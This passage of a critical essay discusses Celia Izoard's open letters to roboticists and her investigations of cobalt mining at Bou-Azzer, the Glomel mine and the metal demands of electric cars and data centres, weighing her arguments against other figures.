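Izoard had been surprised that Souères did not take the robotisation of care seriously, since several departments at LAAS were working on it. Toulouse researchers, including one from LAAS, did test a robot that searched for objects for older people. She decided that his reasons were mainly narcissistic. In her view, taking the project seriously would have meant giving up his image of himself as a scholar in retreat from the world and admitting that he was helping to transform a whole profession. This is not quite fair, because he had given her a good technical reason for his doubts.

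A few lines later, Izoard argues that funding bodies set the limits of research in advance, through the programmes they pay for and the applications they expect. Within those limits the researcher is free, but she compares this freedom to a prisoner's right to walk in the yard. In her account, he feels disinterested and so does not rebel against the world he is helping to produce.

Recent French policy fits this description fairly well. The Académie des technologies (2026), reporting on a session at which the former LAAS director Raja Chatila spoke, presents robotics and AI as a chance for France and Europe to win back their place in research and industry. It describes a state-funded programme that helps projects across the "valley of death" between research and application, the step Souères regarded as none of his business. On the nine-point scale engineers use for the maturity of a technology,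 the programme helps projects move from level 4, where something works in a laboratory, to level 7, where a prototype works in real conditions.

Souères now has more say in these matters. He directs the national research programme in robotics on behalf of CNRS, according to its official profile, *Philippe Souères*. The programme was launched at LAAS-CNRS on 3 February 2026, according to the laboratory's staff page, *Philippe Soueres*. His position makes it harder for him to say that he only wants to draw. He also continues to study movement, and a paper he co-signed in 2026 deals with the control of extra robotic limbs that a person could use alongside their own.

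The same Académie report describes a French team's system for steering catheters gently and precisely through blood vessels. Few people would want its designers to change jobs. If engineers are responsible for how their inventions are used, they also deserve credit for the good uses, and Izoard says little in her letter about how to tell good projects from bad ones.

She ended the letter by hoping for an answer. Souères does not seem to have published one, but she went on writing to people like him. In October 2020 a small press, La Dernière Lettre, published *Merci de changer de métier*, which Izoard subtitled "Letters to the humans who robotise the world". The pocket-sized, 116-page book consists of open letters to researchers, engineers and start-up founders that mix satire with analysis. She returns to companion robots and asks who wants them, whether the automated factory is the employees'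 dream or their bosses', and whether self-driving vehicles are compatible with fighting climate change.

The last question has no settled answer, but it was a good one to put to the people building the vehicles. In 2016, Zia Wadud, Don MacKenzie and Paul Leiby estimated that automation could cut the energy use and emissions of road transport by nearly half or nearly double them. Cars that drive closely together and brake less often save fuel. But if people can sleep or work on the road, they will probably travel further, and cars may drive around empty. An engineer can improve the software without influencing which effect is larger, and this is roughly Izoard's point about the limits of good intentions.

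In 2015 Izoard asked Souères to look at his own role. In the book she tells her readers to change jobs, and in its last pages the engineer Olivier Lefebvre recounts how he came to resign from a start-up that made autonomous vehicles. The publisher describes the book as the opening of a dialogue with designers, although the engineer who speaks in it had come to agree with her.

One objection to resigning is that the company will hire somebody else. A single resignation rarely stops a project, and it may leave the work to people with fewer scruples. But experienced roboticists are hard to replace, and a public resignation can make colleagues think. Engineers who stay often have less influence than they suppose. Raybaud talked to Florence Drouet for *« J’ai quitté le job le plus sexy du XXIe siècle »*, a Le Monde report on young data specialists who gave up their careers. Drouet had written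 algorithms to help robots navigate confined spaces. She had chosen a medical setting to be useful, then realised that her start-up was also supplying technology to the military. Souères might take this as proof that researchers cannot control how their work is applied, but Drouet decided to quit.

Refusal has more effect when people organise it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work and the programme continued. Izoard's title addresses individuals, which makes a political problem look a little too much like a question of personal conscience. This is odd for a writer who thinks people should make decisions about technology collectively.

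The idea of quitting reached far more people in 2022, when eight graduates of the engineering school AgroParisTech used their degree ceremony to urge other students to leave destructive jobs. Lefebvre developed his own argument in *Lettre aux ingénieurs qui doutent* ("Letter to engineers who have doubts"), which L'Échappée published in 2023. In 2024, Contretemps still introduced Izoard by mentioning *Merci de changer de métier*, alongside her new work on mining.

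### Artificial intelligence as a fetish

In that interview she also called the world of screens and artificial intelligence "the fetishes of fetishes", and thought the denial she had studied in nuclear power went further there. The nuclear authorities had only concealed technical problems they could not solve, she said, while digital technology rested on a "collective hallucination" that hid the machines themselves. She described the smartphone as a concentrate of the mining, oil and chemical industries, to which companies have added data extraction.

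Izoard approaches AI as she approached Romeo. She is less interested in whether the machine is intelligent than in what it is made of and whom it serves. She therefore has little to say to someone who finds a language model useful for learning or medical research, and who may think these uses justify the materials. But her approach is a sensible corrective to talk of a "cloud".

The hallucination was already fading when Izoard described it. In Marseille, residents were campaigning against new data centres around the port. In Ireland, data centres used about a fifth of all metered electricity in 2023, and the grid operator had become reluctant to connect more around Dublin.

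## Moroccan cobalt and La Ruée minière au XXIe siècle

Izoard was writing about mining by 2018, when Z's mining issue included her text "Les bas-fonds du capital. L'éternel retour de l'Eldorado" ("The lower depths of capital. The eternal return of Eldorado"). The same year, Mathieu Brier and Naïké Desquesnes published *Mauvaises mines* ("Bad mines"), about struggles against mining companies, with Agone. They had previously reported from Vénissieux for Z.

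Izoard also reported on the recycling of metals from Rouyn-Noranda, Quebec, where the Horne smelter recycles more discarded electronics than any other plant in North America. Bourboulon writes that electronic devices contain about fifty metals, but the smelter recovers only copper and the most precious ones, such as gold, silver and platinum. In 2022, the town's 43,000 residents learned that the authorities had let the smelter exceed the arsenic limit for years. Izoard says it exceeded the limit by 300 times, but the permit then in force allowed 100 nanograms per cubic metre of air, about 33 times the provincial norm of 3.

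Her best-known investigations since then are about a cobalt mine in Morocco (Reporterre, 2023) and a mine in Brittany (Splann, 2024).

### "Responsible" cobalt from Bou-Azzer

BMW stopped buying cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where children work in some of the small mines, and turned to Australia and Morocco. In 2020, it signed a five-year contract with Managem, a mining group that the Moroccan monarchy controls. Graser valued the contract at about 100 million euros in the company's announcement, *Raw material supplies for battery cells*, and said it would cover a fifth of the cobalt BMW needed for its new electric drive trains. BMW promised that Managem's cobalt met the "highest sustainability standards".

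Renault Group (2022) then announced its own agreement with Managem for "low-carbon and responsible" cobalt sulphate, a salt used in batteries. Eljechtimi reports in *Managem to supply Renault with cobalt for EV batteries* that the deal covers 5,000 tonnes a year for seven years, starting in 2025. That much sulphate contains about 1,000 tonnes of cobalt. Morocco mined 2,100 tonnes of cobalt in 2019, compared with 100,000 in Congo, according to Le Monde diplomatique's *La face honteuse du métal bleu* (2024).

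Izoard investigated Managem's mine at Bou-Azzer, in southern Morocco. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarised her findings in *Morocco* (July 2023). Miners described poisonings, neurological illnesses, cancers and lung infections, which they linked to arsenic, and said they could not get these recognised as occupational diseases. Trade unionists spoke of intimidation and arbitrary imprisonment. BMW and Renault replied that Managem's cobalt was certified and that auditors regularly visited its sites. Managem did not respond.

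Interviews cannot establish that arsenic from one mine caused a particular cancer. Doctors would need medical records and a comparison with similar villages elsewhere. But if miners cannot declare their illnesses, those records will not exist, and an auditor who checks the paperwork will find nothing wrong. Izoard similarly complained to Contretemps that studies of the environmental impact of electric cars take little account of water pollution around mines, and that none of their indicators had ever included what was happening at Bou-Azzer.

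In November 2023, the German broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported a measurement of nearly 19,000 micrograms of arsenic per litre at the mine's water source, according to The North Africa Journal's *Morocco* (2023). The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre. They also accused Managem of failing to meet international standards for protecting workers and of acting against critical unions. In a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BMW acknowledged that it had heard allegations that summer, but said the documents it received had looked credible.

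Managem rejected all of this. According to Mining Weekly's *Morocco's Managem says water at cobalt mine safe*, the company said that an audit of its water supplies had shown no irregularities. It also told The North Africa Post, in *Morocco's Managem rejects allegations by German newspaper on arsenic levels*, that it ventilated the underground mine and gave protective equipment to every employee and subcontractor. Drinking water can be clean even if a river is badly polluted, so the statement about water does not settle the matter.

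Since January 2023, German law has required the country's largest companies to look for human-rights and environmental risks at their direct suppliers. Managem was one of BMW's direct suppliers because BMW had chosen to buy cobalt directly so that it would know where the metal came from. According to a German headline in a timeline kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the regulator, BAFA, was examining whether to take proceedings against BMW. According to ObsAnt (2023), a French-language press digest, BAFA had already begun them. The German wording is probably safer, and neither source reports that BAFA had found BMW in breach of the law.

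BMW commissioned an environmental audit, and German reporters learned the results in 2024. According to heise online's *E-cars*, the auditors found high concentrations of arsenic in waste and water collection systems, both on the site and right next to it. They could neither establish nor rule out a link to the mine's operations. Their caution is reasonable for the water, because the cobalt at Bou-Azzer occurs in minerals that contain arsenic, and some arsenic would reach the water even without a mine. Sampling upstream and downstream would help to distinguish this natural arsenic from any released by the mine. The caution makes less sense for the waste on the site, since mine waste is mostly rock that the company has dug up and processed.

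Managem built new basins, dug drainage ditches and cleared sediment from the riverbed. Miriam Saage-Maaß, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, thought this did not go far enough and saw signs of long-standing failures. A separate social audit reported only minor violations, and BMW considered the labour allegations refuted. BMW kept the contract and refused to publish either audit, citing business secrets for the environmental one, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the audits were.

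A few months later, in Solidaires' *Extraction irresponsable du Cobalt au Maroc*, French and Moroccan unions and human-rights groups reported that 254 miners had gone unpaid for five months and been on strike since July. The miners worked for Top Forage, a subcontractor that had not paid their social contributions for years and said it was insolvent. The signatories asked BMW and Renault to act, arguing that companies should not be able to pass their responsibilities down a chain of subcontractors. In March 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited Managem to respond to new allegations about labour rights and water pollution, and again received no reply.

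### How mines disappeared and came back

Izoard published *La Ruée minière au XXIe siècle* ("The mining rush in the twenty-first century") with Seuil in January 2024. The mines she visits in the book include Bou-Azzer and some in Spain. She extends her argument about Foxconn's factories to mining. She argues that people in rich countries stopped thinking about mines just as they were using more metal.

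Debt is part of her explanation. In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund lent to poor countries on condition that they opened their mines to foreign companies. During the same period, in 1988, Ronald Reagan was telling audiences that human invention was making material resources obsolete. Many of the borrowing countries had created state mining companies after independence to keep the proceeds. Peru sold its state mines and guaranteed investors that labour and environmental laws would not change for ten to fifteen years. Between 1991 and 2000, its copper output rose by 53% and its gold output by 83%.

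Mines returned to public debate in the 2000s, when Chinese competition began to threaten Western supplies of metals. In Izoard's account, industrial groups asked governments for secure access to metals and for a public justification. A 2017 World Bank report, prepared with the main mining lobby, provided that justification by presenting mining as essential to the fight against climate change. She compares "Transition" with the older missions of Civilisation, Progress and Development, each of which justified taking other people's resources. She also calls it a state of exception, because governments now invoke it to open mines quickly, even in protected areas.

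Her best evidence is that much of the metal is used for things other than the energy transition. In an interview with the weekly Politis, which Attac reprinted, she says that mines "for the transition" often supply data centres, planes and satellites just as much. An Airbus A380 contains 18 tonnes of titanium. A data centre contains tonnes of backup batteries and billions of components made from dozens of metals, some in quantities of a microgram or less. She calls the digital sector a bottomless pit for metals and says that companies such as Amazon replace their servers every three years.

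That last figure is out of date. Amazon assumed a life of three years in its accounts until 2020 and six by 2024, though it shortened this again for some equipment in 2025 because AI was changing so fast. "Bottomless pit" is also too strong for the common metals. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would need about 2% of the world's copper by 2030, but about a tenth of its gallium, a metal used in chips. Izoard's point is better read as one about growth and priorities. Nobody has asked the public whether hospital scanners or flying taxis should get scarce metals first, and she thinks social movements and democratic institutions should decide.

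Izoard considers "responsible mining" a myth because of the amount of waste that mining produces. Copper ore may contain only 0.4% copper, so a company has to crush 250 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal and then store the other 249 tonnes, often with toxic residues, for centuries. Good engineering can make dams safer and ponds less leaky, which matters a great deal to the people living below them, but it cannot eliminate the waste. Certificates also cover individual mines, whereas Izoard objects to the total amount of mining.

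Her figures for emissions are less reliable. She told Contretemps that mining causes 8% of greenhouse gas emissions, while Bourboulon's summary, which Izoard checked, gives 15 to 20% of carbon emissions. Both figures must include metalworking, and much of that is steelmaking, which long predates electric cars.

Reviewers on the left liked the book. Mainieri (2024), in *Des mines pour sauver la planète ?*, praises its combination of fieldwork with cultural, political and economic analysis, and raises no serious objection. He might have checked more, since his source for calling mining the most polluting industry in the world is Izoard's own 2018 article in Z. He also opens with the claim that the energy transition would require as much metal in twenty years as people have extracted in all of history. Steady growth of about 3.5% a year would have the same effect even without a transition, because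 the total extracted would double every twenty years. This supports Izoard's view that growth is the real problem.

### Thirty-nine million electric cars

To show that the plan is unrealistic, Izoard calculates that replacing every car in France, about 39 million, with an electric one would require more than a year of the world's cobalt production and nearly two years of its lithium production for the batteries. She concludes that France could decarbonise its transport only at another country's expense.

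No country replaces all its cars at once, however. If France did it over 15 to 20 years, and the world's roughly 1.3 billion cars followed at the same pace with similar batteries, the yearly needs would be as follows:

| Share of current world output needed each year | Cobalt | Lithium |
|---|---|---|
| France, over 20 years | 5–6% | just under 10% |
| France, over 15 years | about 7% | about 13% |
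| All the world's cars, over 20 years | about 180% | over 300% |
| All the world's cars, over 15 years | about 240% | over 400% |

The demand from France alone is large but could be met, though it is still unfair because the French are less than 1% of the world's population. For the whole world, mines would have to produce several times as much lithium as they do now, not counting the lithium needed for phones and laptops. This is a better argument for Izoard's position than the one she gives, because it does not depend on replacing all the cars at once.

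But mining output and battery chemistry both change. World lithium production nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel, made up almost half of the battery capacity in new electric cars in 2024. Sodium batteries need no lithium either, though they store less energy for their weight. Even batteries with cobalt need not contain as much as Izoard assumes. Solidaires says that Renault's 5,000 tonnes of cobalt sulphate would be enough for 300,000 batteries, which works out to about 3.5 kilograms of cobalt each. At that rate, all of France's cars would need about 136,000 tonnes, roughly seven months of world production in 2023.

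Recycling is also more promising here than at Rouyn-Noranda. A car battery holds kilograms of metal in one place, and European rules will require recyclers to recover 90% of its cobalt and half its lithium by the end of 2027. Recycling will not help much while the number of electric cars is growing quickly, because few old batteries are available, but it should reduce the need for mining later.

The cobalt example is therefore now outdated, and the lithium example less so. We can learn little from either about copper, which every electric car needs whatever its battery is made of.

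### Coal and oil also come out of the ground

Petrol cars also depend on extraction. The world extracts roughly 15 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas each year and burns nearly all of it, whereas the metal in a battery lasts for years and can be recycled into another. A fair comparison should also include the rock that miners move for each tonne of metal. Joey Nijnens and colleagues included it in a 2023 study in *Joule* and still found that the energy transition would require substantially less mining than the fossil system does.

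Izoard replies that oil, coal, gas and metals are all mining, and that people need to stop treating the subsoil as a shop. She adds that two-thirds of mines are in areas at risk of drought, where they compete with residents for water. Her position is consistent, but it doesn't much help a government that has to decide what people will drive in the next ten years. If the choice is between two kinds of mining, the smaller one is better, even for someone who wants to end both.

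Izoard overstates her case when she tells Politis that electric cars in France or Germany merely move carbon emissions to the countries that produce the metals. BMW says that making the battery cells can account for up to 40% of a fully electric car's emissions, so the part that moves abroad is considerable. But the International Council on Clean Transportation, which included battery production, estimated in 2021 that a medium-sized electric car in Europe causes about two-thirds less greenhouse gas over its life than a petrol one. Izoard's complaint that such studies neglect water is fair, but it does not support her claim about carbon.

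She also distrusts the comparison itself. She argues that once experts measure everything in tonnes of carbon, they can justify felling a forest for solar panels, as with a project in French Guiana that the Kali'na people of the village of Prospérité oppose. In her view, nothing could justify or compensate for the loss of a forest that people live in and love. The Kali'na would understandably agree, but oil wells, coal mines and a hotter climate destroy such places too, and refusing to compare losses mostly helps whatever damage is already under way to continue.

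Izoard is more persuasive when she is less absolute. She accepts that lithium could help reduce emissions if governments invested heavily in public transport and reserved lithium for cargo bikes and small electric vehicles. The battery of a large SUV could supply a hundred or more cargo bikes. She would also require companies to publish a metal footprint alongside their carbon footprint, which would at least show where the metal goes.

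### Guillaume Pitron and the mine next door

Guillaume Pitron, a French journalist, had reached a wider public with *La Guerre des métaux rares* ("The rare metals war") in 2018. He too showed that green and digital technologies depend on dirty mines, many of them in China. The preface to his talk, Institut Diderot's *La guerre des métaux rares* (2021), connects this dependence to sovereignty, since Europe's needs are growing faster than known resources, almost all of which are outside Europe.

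Izoard accuses Pitron of giving politicians and industrialists a useful argument for new mines in Europe. She reads him as arguing that poor countries produce dirty metals and that France, under better rules, could produce clean ones. She replies that European mines would add to foreign ones instead of replacing them. By her figures, Europe produces only 3% of the minerals it consumes, and it would have to cut industrial output to a tenth to supply even a fraction of the metals its industry needs. She says companies use talk of relocation to make local opponents feel guilty.

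This is a little hard on Pitron, who also argued that people in rich countries would change how they consume only when they had to live with the damage from mining near their own homes. He and Izoard both want that damage to be visible, but they disagree about whether seeing it would reduce consumption. She has the better case, since France mined coal at home for two centuries without using noticeably less of it. The European Union's 2024 law on critical raw materials also fits her prediction, since it sets a target of extracting 10% of annual consumption within the Union by 2030 but does not limit consumption.

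Pitron would still have a point if European rules made mines much cleaner, and Izoard tested whether they do by investigating a mine in Brittany. *Intoxication minière en Bretagne* (Izoard, Large and Le Gall, 2024), a Splann investigation, examined the Glomel mine run by Imerys, which also plans a large lithium mine in the Allier, in central France. Glomel supplies a quarter of the world's refined andalusite, a heat-resistant industrial mineral, and the state had just allowed Imerys to dig a new pit and continue mining until 2044.

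Izoard told Politis that Imerys claimed to have almost no impact on the environment, and that official information relied on the company's own monitoring. She sampled riverbed sediment downstream of the mine and upstream of pumping stations for drinking water. It contained cadmium and cobalt, as well as nickel at 20 to 60 times the guideline values for a healthy river. Rocks can release nickel naturally, so comparing the results with streams the mine doesn't affect is as important here as at Bou-Azzer. Splann was frank about its hopes, writing that a successful campaign could affect the lithium project and the whole revival of French mining. According to Splann, the judicial authorities had opened an inquiry by April 2026, after the news site revealed a large chemical spill at the mine.
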